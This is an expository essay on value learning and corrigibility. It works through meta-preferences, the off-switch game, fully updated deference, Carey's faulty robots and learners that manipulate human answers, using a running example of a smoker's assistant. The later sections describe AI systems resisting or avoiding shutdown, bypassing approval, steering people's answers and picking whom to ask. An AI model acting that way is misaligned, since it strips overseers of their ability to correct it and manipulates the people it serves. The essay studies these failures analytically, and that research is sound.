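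Armstrong expects most conflicts between preferences to end in compromise, because preferences are rarely complete opposites. An altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with violent online games. Nicotine gum might satisfy 70 percent of the smoker's craving and 80 percent of her preference for abstaining. If the craving has a weight of 35 and the preference for abstaining has a weight of 40, gum scores 56.5, a cigarette scores 35, and bringing nothing scores 40, so the assistant brings gum. If the craving has a weight of only 10, gum scores 39 and bringing nothing still scores 40, so the assistant brings nothing.

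The earlier version uses the weights the system expects her values to have in future, discounted by a thousandth a day, rather than today's weights, so that wishes based on a mistake fade away. In its example, a man wants to be slim, but the system gives slimness a low weight now because it foresees that he will find dieting unpleasant, give up, and come to accept his flaws. This approach would work badly for the smoker. Suppose the system foresees that she will hold out for thirty days, give in, and then tell herself that life is short. Those thirty days make up only about 3 percent of the discounted future, so an objection with a weight of 50 shrinks to about 1.5. The assistant would ignore her instruction because it expects her to give in, even though she gave the instruction to guard against giving in.

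The weights also need a common scale. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong scales each preference so that the gap between the best and worst the person could do for it equals 1. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI safety, objected that two people who differ only in how capable they are would then be assigned different values. The scale also depends on when it is set. In Armstrong's example, one goal depends almost entirely on what happens the next day, while another requires the same act every day for ten years, much like wanting a cigarette tonight and wanting to quit for good. Two days later, the first goal would have hardly any range left, and rescaling it then would make what remained count as much as the whole ten years. Armstrong would fix the scale once and keep it. Dai replied that people would almost certainly regret this, which suggested to him that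 something was wrong with the idea. Armstrong thinks any method based on differences in expected future value has the same problem.

Armstrong is also reluctant to discard any preference completely. He argues that a faint preference does little harm and that most AI catastrophes involve goals that are too simple. One reader imagined a thousand faint preferences, each meant to score at most 1. One of them is defined incorrectly and scores a million in a world full of paperclips, so a system that adds up the scores would make paperclips. Armstrong agreed that a soft minimum, which depends mostly on the least satisfied preferences, would be safer than a sum.

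Dai's more serious objection is that many people seem to him to have terrible meta-preferences, though he would worry less if the scheme were applied only to someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill. Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences and less to the meta-preferences, and that he was still working on the problem of confident but ignorant meta-preferences. This would save the woman with anorexia, but only because a designer had decided that hers was one of those cases, since nothing in her own preferences identifies it as one. Dai accepts this implication. He thinks that if ethics has true answers, avoiding a terrible outcome requires some paternalism about how people reason, and Armstrong's scheme has none. The scheme does correct mistakes of fact, so a smoker who believed that cigarettes cured asthma would lose that reason for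 wanting them. But Armstrong concedes that if a person is evil, the reward function built from her preferences will be evil too.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* points out that people often state principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. The smoker might sincerely say that her considered judgement should always override her impulses, but an assistant that gave this statement a weight of 100 would stop her from dancing at weddings. The essay also criticizes the scheme for taking its principles from many separate answers, each given with no memory of the others, and never building a single model of the person.

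### Levels that generate and levels that patch

All these rules need a stopping point. Armstrong stipulates one, a single level above the polite diner's. A comment on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* instead proposes adding levels forever. Each level would endorse or reject only the level beneath it, and the true weight of a desire would be the limit as the number of levels grows. The commenter admits that this limit may not exist. Suppose the smoker rejects her craving, then decides that she polices herself too much, then suspects that this was an excuse, and then tires of suspecting herself. If each thought completely cancels the one before, the craving is rejected after one thought, restored after two, and rejected again after three, so its weight never settles.

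Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, looks to the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of communication for a better stopping place. In one example, a driver flashes his headlights to tell another driver that her lights need checking. He expects her to wonder why he did it and conclude that he thinks something is wrong with her lights. His plan therefore includes a model of her, which includes her model of him, and Steiner counts four layers in total. He quotes Daniel Dennett, who suspects that people can keep track of only five or six. People seldom need that many, because by the fourth layer it may no longer matter that the first was a crude model of how drivers behave.

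Learning a person's values leads to a similar regress. Her values aren't written down anywhere in her brain, so a learner can identify them only through some model of her. If the learner should use the model she thinks is best, it also needs a model of her opinions about models, and then a way to interpret those opinions.

One approach treats each level of preferences as generating the level below. The same person judges at every level, so the learner can look for a fixed point, meaning a set of values that someone who held them would endorse. Suppose that a smoker who gives her craving a weight of $c$ would conclude, on reflection, that it deserves $8 + 0.2c$. Starting from 60, she says 20. A smoker with a weight of 20 says 12, and one with 12 says 10.4. The answers settle at 10, the only weight that someone who had it would not change. Real people may have more than one fixed point. A smoker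 who gives her craving full weight may also fully defend it, while one who gives it no weight despises it. Both positions are then fixed points, and the starting weight determines which one the learner reaches.

A fixed point can also be far from where the smoker began. Each version of her may approve of the next without the first approving of the last. She might agree to care a little less about her cravings, the person she becomes might extend this to food, and the next to company, until the last is content to sit in a quiet room. Armstrong worries that an idealised human who reflected for a very long time could drift like this, or wander at random until she happened to settle. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes the same trade-off for philosophy in general. Giving philosophy more weight makes the result more coherent but increases the risk of losing something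 that people care about. Steiner hopes for a fixed point that stays close to real humans by some measure, but doesn't say which measure.

He prefers to treat the higher levels as patches, meaning corrections to first-order preferences, with the corrections quickly getting smaller. The smoker's craving starts at 60, her objection takes off 50, second thoughts add back 10 and third thoughts take off 2. A learner that stopped at her second thoughts would get 20 instead of 18, which is close enough. The levels can also differ in kind, so a rule of thumb can correct a craving even if the two don't come from one complete model of a person.

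Patches work only if the corrections shrink, and they may not, as with the smoker who keeps reversing her last thought. Steiner also sees a flaw in his analogy. A driver's mind contains a model of the other driver, which contains a smaller model of the first driver, and so on. With meta-preferences, the model of a person who has a preference sits inside a larger model of a person who has a preference about it, so the models grow with each level. The analogy may still fit real people, since hardly anyone has a fourth-order preference about smoking.

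### What a person would endorse on reflection

Companies train language models very differently from any of the methods above. According to IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, developers still train them on preferences, some from people and some generated by other models. Meta-preferences enter mainly through written descriptions of how a model should behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models, discourages Claude from fostering reliance on itself that isn't in a person's interest. It defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then simply supply it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to get better at programming. This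 is close to a rule that a person's wishes about herself should shape how Claude treats her requests.

Under the document, Claude should consider and balance a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, but there is no formula for doing so. On the smoker's fourth night, her immediate desire is a cigarette and her final goal may be to get some sleep. Wellbeing favours the instruction. Autonomy, which includes a right to make decisions about her own life, supports both messages, because she made both decisions. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and a refusal could easily count as either care or paternalism.

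Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules. It makes exceptions where mistakes would be very harmful, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The last exception fits the smoker at eleven o'clock fairly well, because if she knows that her assistant decides each case on its merits, she has an incentive to make up reasons that would persuade it.

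A test of what she would endorse on reflection also requires someone to actually reflect. Steiner has pointed out that a system asked what humans would want if they knew more and thought faster can answer from a stereotype of improved people, without simulating anyone learning or thinking. That stereotype probably includes not smoking. The system would then be right about the woman in withdrawal, but it would also override the healthy woman who has thought for months and decided that she would rather smoke.

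The alternative is to ask people for the values they endorse. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, a draft paper by Edelman (2021), defines a value as a policy about what to pay attention to, and uses that definition to build a ranking of options that could replace revealed preferences. Edelman thinks revealed preferences are hard to displace because they are simple, apply to everything, and give robust and detailed information, so a replacement would have to match them on all of these. In the smoker's case, the assistant would ask what she attends to when she chooses well. She might say her breathing on the stairs, or whether she feels in charge of her evening. These are better clues to her values than a count of cigarettes. But the definition doesn't show that people can give such answers reliably. The obvious test would be to see whether she gives the same answers on Monday and on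 Friday night.

### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the premise, shared by all the proposals so far, that an assistant should serve a person's suitably corrected preferences. They don't claim to have a decisive argument for any one thesis, but several of their points apply directly to the smoker.

A single number can't always represent what people value, because some values have no common scale. Weighted synthesis has to assign weights, such as 60 to a smoker's craving and 40 to self-command. If the smoker has never traded one for the other, those weights may not exist, and the system will have invented them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades. For example, a driver may well accept an extra five minutes to avoid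 a toll.

People construct their preferences from reasons and values. A learner that records only the preference loses the reason, so it can't tell whether the preference should survive a change of circumstances. A smoker who quit because she was pregnant and one who quit because she hated being controlled by a craving could have identical weights on the day they quit. A year later, only the second still has her reason. Adding more levels of meta-preferences doesn't help if each level holds only rankings.

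A reward function that depends only on the present state can't take account of an earlier instruction. One proposed fix is to use temporal logics or "reward machines", whose rewards depend on a record of what has happened so far.

Their main proposal is to change the target so that a general-purpose assistant meets the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in them should help negotiate. A narrower system should meet standards specific to its task. People already think about human jobs this way. When a patient asks for the cigarettes he told a nurse to lock away, a good nurse follows a practice that patients, doctors and hospitals can all accept, rather than first working out his reward function. He knew roughly what that practice was when he gave her the packet.

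This could leave the smoker worse off. Negotiators who have never smoked might agree that household assistants should refuse cigarettes to everyone, or tobacco companies might win a rule that the latest request always counts. A standard that treated all smokers alike would also fail one of the two equally impatient smokers, because they want opposite things from their assistants. To serve both, it would have to tell assistants to follow each person's own standing instructions, perhaps with a delay and a confirmation before cancelling one. Meta-preferences would then matter again, but because people had agreed that a good assistant follows such instructions. Watson asked why a higher-order desire should have any authority over the others, and on this view it has none of its own. The same agreement could make an exception for someone who asks never to be given food.

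## Why a learner accepts an override, and when it stops

Any of these ways of building in meta-preferences can leave an assistant with the wrong reward function. The designer may have invented the weights, or chosen a rule that obeys someone who asks never to be given food. The person can then try to override the assistant, but this works only if the assistant lets her. A machine that pursues almost any goal has a reason to resist because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Value learning gives the assistant a reason to accept the override, because a learner that is unsure what she wants can learn something from it.

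### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this reason into a small model. A robot is considering an act that has value $U$ for a human. Its objective is to do what is best for her, but only she knows $U$. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

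A human who makes no mistakes lets the robot act exactly when $U$ is positive. If switching off counts as 0 and $E$ is the average over the robot's beliefs, its options are worth

$$\text{act: } E[U] \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{wait: } E[\max(U, 0)]$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is never below $U$ or 0, waiting is never the worse choice. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

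Suppose the smoker's assistant finds a packet of cigarettes in her coat and is inclined to throw it away. Throwing it away is worth 10 if she has forgotten the packet and would be glad to be rid of it, and −10 if she is keeping it for her brother.

| Chance that she wants it gone | Act at once | Wait for her answer | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 99% | 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

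The gain equals the loss her veto would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this gain to the value of free information, which is never negative for someone who uses it well. Here, the information is whether $U$ is above or below zero.

Her pressing the switch gives the robot information only because her decision depends on $U$. If she pressed it at random, she would be as likely to stop a good act as a bad one, and the robot would do at least as well by following its own best guess.

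A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to accept an override by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. But this also makes the robot less useful, and in simulations the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. It would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch, because its estimate of what it should do is fairly accurate and she is a poor judge of whether it is doing the right thing.

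Say that the smoker gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$, whether the right answer is yes or no, and that the assistant is right about the packet with probability $p$. Waiting is then worth

$$10\,p\,(1-e) - 10\,(1-p)\,e = 10\,(p - e)$$

and acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$. Waiting wins when $e < 1-p$, so she has to be wrong less often than the assistant is. At 60 percent confidence, the assistant waits if her error rate is below 40 percent. At 99 percent it has to be below 1 percent. Someone who answers one question in fifty wrongly is reliable by most standards, but an assistant that is 99 percent sure would do better to ignore her.

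The assistant has more reason to wait for her answer when the stakes are high. If the loss from throwing the packet away by mistake were 500 instead of 10, an assistant that was 99 percent sure would still wait as long as she erred less than about a third of the time. So it could have good reason to ask about rare disasters long after it had stopped asking about small matters.

Her mistakes may also go mostly one way. Suppose that on the fourth night of withdrawal she would never approve a bad act, but her craving would make her veto a good one nine times in ten. If the assistant is 60 percent confident that throwing the packet away is good, waiting is worth 0.6 and acting is worth 2, so it throws the packet away while she shouts at it to stop. It reasons like the learner that ignored her repeated requests for a cigarette because she would have made them anyway. That learner was right to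 discount what she said under a craving, and doing so let it follow her standing instruction. But if it discounts "stop" in the same way, it loses its reason to accept the override.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

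$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the act go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain from her judgement. It shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of $U$, or if she would press the switch almost regardless of $U$. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were operated at random, independently of $U$.

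### Fully updated deference

The robot defers because it is uncertain, and a good learner becomes less uncertain over time. The article *Problem of fully updated deference* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes what happens when the learner has little left to learn.

If the assistant is 99.99 percent sure about the packet and the smoker makes no mistakes, waiting is worth 9.999 points and acting 9.998. If interrupting her loses more than a thousandth of a point, it is better not to ask. An assistant that can predict her answer perfectly gains nothing from hearing it. When it expects a no, it drops the plan without being told if it trusts her judgement, but if it thinks she is mistaken, waiting only lets her block a plan it considers right.

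A machine may also resist an override before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will finish. In Arbital's example, an AI system gives equal probability to three utility functions, which play the same role as reward functions. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the right one must be the second or the third. Arbital gives no numbers, but suppose that the system would score 100 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. A compromise between the two scores 40 whichever is right. If the system shuts down, people will themselves pursue what they want, but less efficiently, and score 60.

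Guessing is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 60, but the system can score nearly 100 by avoiding the switch, studying people to find out which utility function is right, and then pursuing it. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but it can do that without letting them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation. The human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

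Trying to block this option by making the system believe that it can't learn the right utility function from watching people doesn't help. The system was willing to shut down only because it believed that people would act on that function, and in that case it could learn the function by watching them. Uncertainty that no observation could remove doesn't help either, because a system that will always give two utility functions equal probability maximises their average, just as if a designer had made that average its fixed goal.

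This last possibility is serious for the smoker. Her overrides are part of her behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them too. If the pair in which she wants to be free of cigarettes and the pair in which she likes smoking both give a 95 percent chance that she will shout "stop", her shout multiplies the odds between them by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, and repeating it would not change those odds.

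A machine doesn't need overriding if it has correctly learned everything about what people want. But a learner that starts from a wrong assumption can end up just as confident, and that is the learner people most need to be able to override.

### Russell's reply

In 2022 Russell briefly debated this problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in comments published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. The post illustrates MIRI's argument with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, pointing out that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks them, learns that it is red, and carries on.

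Russell thought this misunderstood the proposal. A machine could end up certain of such a goal only if its designers had given zero probability to nearly everything people want. An assistance game should start from weak assumptions and converge gradually, with the machine acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Staying switched on to observe is also an action. If it might do harm, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine has a reason to announce that it plans to stay on and let people decide. Russell also considered a machine that rules out the true utility function but keeps one close enough that people get 99.9 percent of the value. People would probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

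Yudkowsky answered that a machine doesn't have to be certain before it stops learning. It stops when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and it can predict this point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle far from what they value. Even a perfect rule would produce a machine that never needed correcting, rather than one that accepted correction, so if the programmers had left out a line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it.

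According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of people that they are unable to correct. Russell's reply deals well with a learner that is merely ignorant. The harder case is a learner that considers every possible reward function but misreads the evidence because it has a fixed and false view of how people make mistakes. An assistant that models the smoker's errors more carefully would do better. Suppose it knew that her judgement suffers only late at night and that she is wrong about 5 percent of the time in the morning. At 60 percent confidence, waiting to ask her over breakfast would be worth 5.5, while acting without asking would be worth only 2. But the idea that her judgement suffers late at night is an assumption about her planner, and her behaviour can't fully confirm it.

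### Carey's faulty robots

The proof that the robot should wait also assumes that its starting beliefs match the true odds. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption by having Nature draw $U$ at the start from a probability distribution that both players know. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption and examines what happens when the robot's programmers have made a mistake.

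In Carey's first game, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. She knows which it is and tells the robot what to do. The robot starts out treating the two values as equally likely. In one case in ten, unknown to the robot, its code has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it counts the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty robot expects the risky option to bring 2 or 54, both better than 1, and takes it whatever she says. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of games, or 2.5 per game on average. The other games bring her at most 2 each, which is too little to make up for that loss, so she would be better off without the robot whatever orders she gives.

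Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to obey doesn't help. The human's order to shut down only gives the robot evidence about what she values, and the faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever she values. Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown order. The human can now tell the robot to take the safe option and shut it down if it does anything else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

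But the faulty robot avoids the place where the switch works if it can. The obvious fixes are also fragile. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. Carey also tries giving the robot a shutdown reward exactly equal to what it would have expected to get by carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example because the robot can put the switch's parts to another use.

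Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so they don't measure how often such faults occur. But a wrong sign is an ordinary programming error, and a wrong prior could do similar damage. Suppose the smoker's assistant assigns zero probability to the possibility that a person who has quit would ever decide, on reflection, to smoke again. Bayesian updating multiplies that zero by the strength of the evidence, so the probability stays at zero. It would stay there even if the healthy woman who thought for months before deciding to smoke explained her decision every day.

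People use an off switch when everything else has gone wrong, so it should work even if the designers made mistakes elsewhere. Carey would prefer a system whose obedience depends only on one small, verified module. The uncertainty argument instead depends on the whole prior and the whole reward function being correct, and an override is most useful when one of those is wrong.

### The robot that takes the long way round

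A learner can avoid corrections even without a bug if it judges its plans wrongly. Paul Christiano gives an example on Arbital of a robot delivering an item from a shop. The robot is 60 percent sure that the user wants the item at home and 40 percent sure that he wants it at the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and delivering it to the wrong place is worth 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and if he sees the robot going the wrong way, he will correct it.

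The robot uses a simple and common method of picking the reward function that best explains the evidence so far, then choosing the plan that scores highest on it. That reward function currently rewards going home. If the robot passes the restaurant, there is a 40 percent chance that the human will send it to the office, which is a failure under that reward function.

| How the robot scores its plans | Passes the restaurant | Avoids the restaurant |
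|---|---|---|
| By its current best guess, "home" | 0.6 | 1 |
| By whatever the user really wants | 1 | 0.6 |

A robot that scores its plans by its current best guess at what the person wants should accept a detour that loses up to 0.4 in reward to avoid hearing from him. A robot that scored its plans by what he really wants would give up as much reward to find him. Both robots have the same beliefs, so uncertainty alone doesn't make a learner welcome correction. The learner also has to account for its uncertainty when it values its plans, as it does in the off-switch game.

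The avoidance depends on the robot foreseeing that feedback will change its goal. Christiano finds that even a robot that would ignore the feedback would take the detour if the user might switch it off. The smoker's assistant could behave the same way, waiting until she was in the shower to throw out her cigarettes. To fix this, Christiano proposes teaching the robot that users want it to hear their corrections, or giving it a fixed definition of its goal that takes future evidence into account. He doesn't think the problem is a serious obstacle to value learning.

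A small change in training can create a similar incentive. *AssistanceZero* trains an assistant to help a player build houses in the video game Minecraft, and the two share a reward. In one experiment, the researchers tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may then have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

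### When the assistant knows something she doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side have private information. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code written for one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

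| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0. This is worth $(-1+5)/4 = 1$ on average. The two do better, averaging $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$, if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for 2.0. Her policy is the same, but when the assistant asks, she can now tell which code it has.

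So an assistant that fully shares the goal of a user who makes no mistakes can still do best by sometimes bypassing her. Garber and colleagues find that always waiting for her remains optimal if the assistant has no relevant information that she lacks, or if it can tell her everything it has seen. If she has no relevant information that the assistant lacks, it never needs to ask her.

Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking under the best policy for the pair. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets fewer chances to say no. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect.

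She gains on average when the assistant follows the best policy, so these results don't show that it is working against her. She can still lose on a particular occasion. If the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking her on a computer with version 2.0, she loses a point that her veto would have saved. But the results do show that a designer can't judge how well an assistant serves someone by how much it defers. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a rational human and free feedback, all of which an earlier analysis by Freedman and Gleave found necessary for the main results of the original game. An assistant in a real house would have to weigh each question against the nuisance of asking it.

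An assistant can learn a lot from a correction if it has a good model of the person making it. When the assistant in *AssistanceZero* builds a wall too high and the player breaks one block, it works out the right height and removes the other extra blocks. It plans its moves using a neural network that predicts the player's goal and next action. In the paper's experiments, models that treated players as near-perfect planners predicted real players badly, and the most helpful assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real people. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating one.

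The players could correct the assistant's work but had no off switch, so the study doesn't show how it would respond to one. The assistant learns well from corrections because it predicts people well. A learner that understands a person well enough to learn from one broken block may soon predict most of her corrections, and then it has less reason to wait for them.

### Deference as a rule

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in itself, rather than relying on the assistant being uncertain. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The assistant has five scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that the assistant never gains overall by giving up deference for the sake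 of the task.

Waiting for approval scores +1 for deference, and acting without it scores −1. Suppose that throwing out the smoker's packet is worth between −10 and 10, as before, and that deference has a weight of 50. Acting without permission then lowers the assistant's score by 100 points compared with waiting, while the task can change it by at most 20. If the weights in between are small enough, the assistant waits for her answer no matter how sure it is or how often she is wrong. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the assistant also leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

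Nayebi shows that a corrigible assistant can still leave people worse off, and that an assistant can benefit people without being corrigible. The proof that this design helps people assumes a vigilant overseer, who switches the assistant off whenever she has reason to think that acting would be worse than stopping. The smoker's mistakes therefore still matter, because this assistant obeys her even when she is wrong. In the off-switch game, her mistakes could instead lead the assistant to ignore her.

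A developer would also have to train a system to estimate the five scores, and its estimates would contain errors. For a single decision, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to those errors and to how far the assistant's planning falls short of optimal. Nayebi extends the bound to many rounds and to copies the assistant makes of itself, but under much stricter conditions. The gaps between the weights must be larger than anything the assistant could gain in later rounds. With the theorem's weights, this is possible only if each round counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before, and such steep discounting would make the assistant of little use to someone trying to quit smoking.

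Nayebi also proves that no general test can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever break these rules. But a checker can efficiently decide whether the agent will break them within a limited number of steps.

In all these versions of the off-switch game, the human can only let the assistant act or stop it. This is compatible with the smoker's standing instruction, since an assistant could always obey "stop" and still refuse to bring her cigarettes. On the fourth night, she could switch it off and walk to the shop. But a veto doesn't help the dying woman on the balcony, because the assistant is failing her by not acting, and switching it off won't bring her a cigarette.

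## How a learner that predicts human responses can steer them

In the off-switch game, the robot can wait for the human's answer or ignore it, but it can't change what she says. The smoker's assistant has more options because it talks to her all day and chooses when to ask a question, how to word it and what to mention beforehand. If it can predict her response to each of these choices, it can steer her by making the one that leads to the response it scores highest. Armstrong (2015) warned in *Motivated Value Selection* that a learner might manipulate the process that selects its values.

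### A question with a preferred answer

Christiano's delivery robot was 60 percent sure that the user wanted the item at home rather than at the office. It avoided him because it scored its plans by its current best guess. One fix is to score the delivery by the user's answer, so that a home delivery counts as a success if he says "home" when the robot asks. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) and the discussion below it describe a flaw in this fix. If the trip to the office uses more energy and the robot's reward penalizes energy use, the robot will get the user to say "home" whenever it can.

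Armstrong gives no numbers, but suppose that home delivery is worth 1 if the user says "home", and office delivery is worth 0.7 if he says "office", because the longer trip loses 0.3. Delivering to the place he didn't name is worth nothing. With a neutral question, the robot can expect

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$$

The robot may also have learned that he always says "home" if it asks, "Shall I save you the trouble of carrying it back from the office?" Asking that question guarantees the robot the full reward of 1. The result is different if the reward depends on what he wanted before the robot spoke, and his answer is only evidence of that.

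| What the robot does | His answer sets the reward | His earlier wish sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks neutrally and goes where he says | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Secures the answer "home" and goes home | 1 | 0.6 |

In the last column, he answers "home" to the leading question whatever he wants, so his answer carries no information, and going home is right only 60 percent of the time.

Both robots look for the user and do what he says, so an observer who judged them by how readily they accept correction could not tell them apart. The difference in effort between the two deliveries can also be small. If office delivery were worth 0.99, the neutral question would be worth 0.996, and the leading one would still be worth more as long as asking it carried no penalty.

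### Half past ten in the smoker's house

The smoker's assistant can gain in the same way by prompting her to revoke her standing instruction. Suppose the designer, wanting to respect changes of mind, defined the reward by whatever she says at eleven o'clock. If she says the instruction stands, the assistant has to help her through the craving, and the evening is worth 4. If she cancels it, the assistant fetches a cigarette, she enjoys it, and the evening is worth 9.

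Left to herself, she cancels the instruction one evening in five, so an average evening is worth 5. But the assistant has noticed that if it tells her at half past ten that she has had a hard day and has been strong for a long time, she cancels the instruction seven evenings in ten. Making the remark raises the average to $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 4 = 7.5$.

Suppose instead that the reward is a fixed fact about her, and that on the extra evenings when she cancels, she would be better off without the cigarette. Smoking on those evenings gives her 0 points instead of the 4 she would have had without it. These evenings make up half of the total, so the remark loses 2 points on average instead of gaining 2.5.

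The assistant in this story obeys every override, and it benefits from her power to cancel the instruction. It doesn't have to lie either, since she may well have had a hard day. Requiring a three-day delay and a confirmation would filter out many cravings, but it would also give the assistant three days to make more remarks.

The learner could also choose whom to ask. *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility* describes an agent that considers it equally likely that people want cakes or deaths, and that can produce deaths more easily. It learns which is better by asking people. A hundred people called Harry would answer "Cake!" and one person called Gertrude would answer "Death!" An agent that adopts whatever answer it gets has a reason to ask Gertrude, who will answer honestly. Similarly, if the smoker's instruction lapses when a friend agrees, an assistant that chooses which friend to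 ask can pick one who will agree.

A machine's choice of which options to offer can have the same effect, even without any plan to influence the person. Researchers discussing CIRL at MIRI considered someone with circular preferences, who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The machine is left with two hypotheses, that she likes B best or that she likes C best, and it loses a point if it offers all three. To avoid the penalty, it offers only B and C. She picks B, and the machine becomes confident that she likes B best, even though she would pick C most often if offered all three.

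Designers sometimes influence answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes three ways to design training and interfaces so that people's stated preferences fit the model that a learning algorithm assumes. The aim is to make people's answers a better guide to their underlying reward functions without changing those functions. A learner that controlled the same interface could use it to make the answers a worse guide.

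A richer theory of the smoker wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive. Armstrong expects a learner to manipulate its conclusions about bias, knowledge and even meta-preferences if its reward depends on them. In his example, someone on a transparent balcony believes that she is safe but automatically feels that she is in danger. A learner that understands this distinction can model her better, but it can also call a given reaction a belief, a bias or a preference, whichever makes her reward function easiest to satisfy.

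### The window and the house

When people change their minds, they often approve of the result. In another of Armstrong's examples, a person is in a room with an AI system and a closed window. She values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1, and the system can make one of four suggestions.

| Suggestion | Resulting state of the window | Its value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Open the window | Open | 1 |
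| Keep it shut | Closed | 2 |
| Look up the local pollution | Closed | 3 |
| Watch a video about mountain climbing | Open | 4 |

The video makes her think about fresh air and permanently changes how she feels about an open window. The system needs only a rough forecast of this effect to suggest the video. She then opens the window herself and is happy with it, so asking her afterwards would not reveal a problem. If the system had instead frightened her about pollution, she would have been just as happy with the window closed.

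The system can't recognise the video as manipulation without a theory of how the person errs. People see it as manipulation because they already know that only the window matters in this story, and that an open window is the same thing with or without the video. The system has only four slightly different worlds and a person who ranks them consistently. If it assumes that she never errs, nothing counts as manipulation. If it assumes that her behaviour reveals nothing about her preferences over windows, it can conclude that she wanted the window open all along.

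Armstrong wants a theory in between that gives an open window the same value before and after the video. He admits that even this theory is strictly false, because she has no settled true value for the system to recover. He would use her meta-preferences to judge the video's influence, by asking how she would regard it if she knew all the facts. This seems right, because the example depends on some such judgement. A video can remind someone that she loves fresh air, and pollution figures can be new information, but Armstrong stipulates that her fright is irrational.

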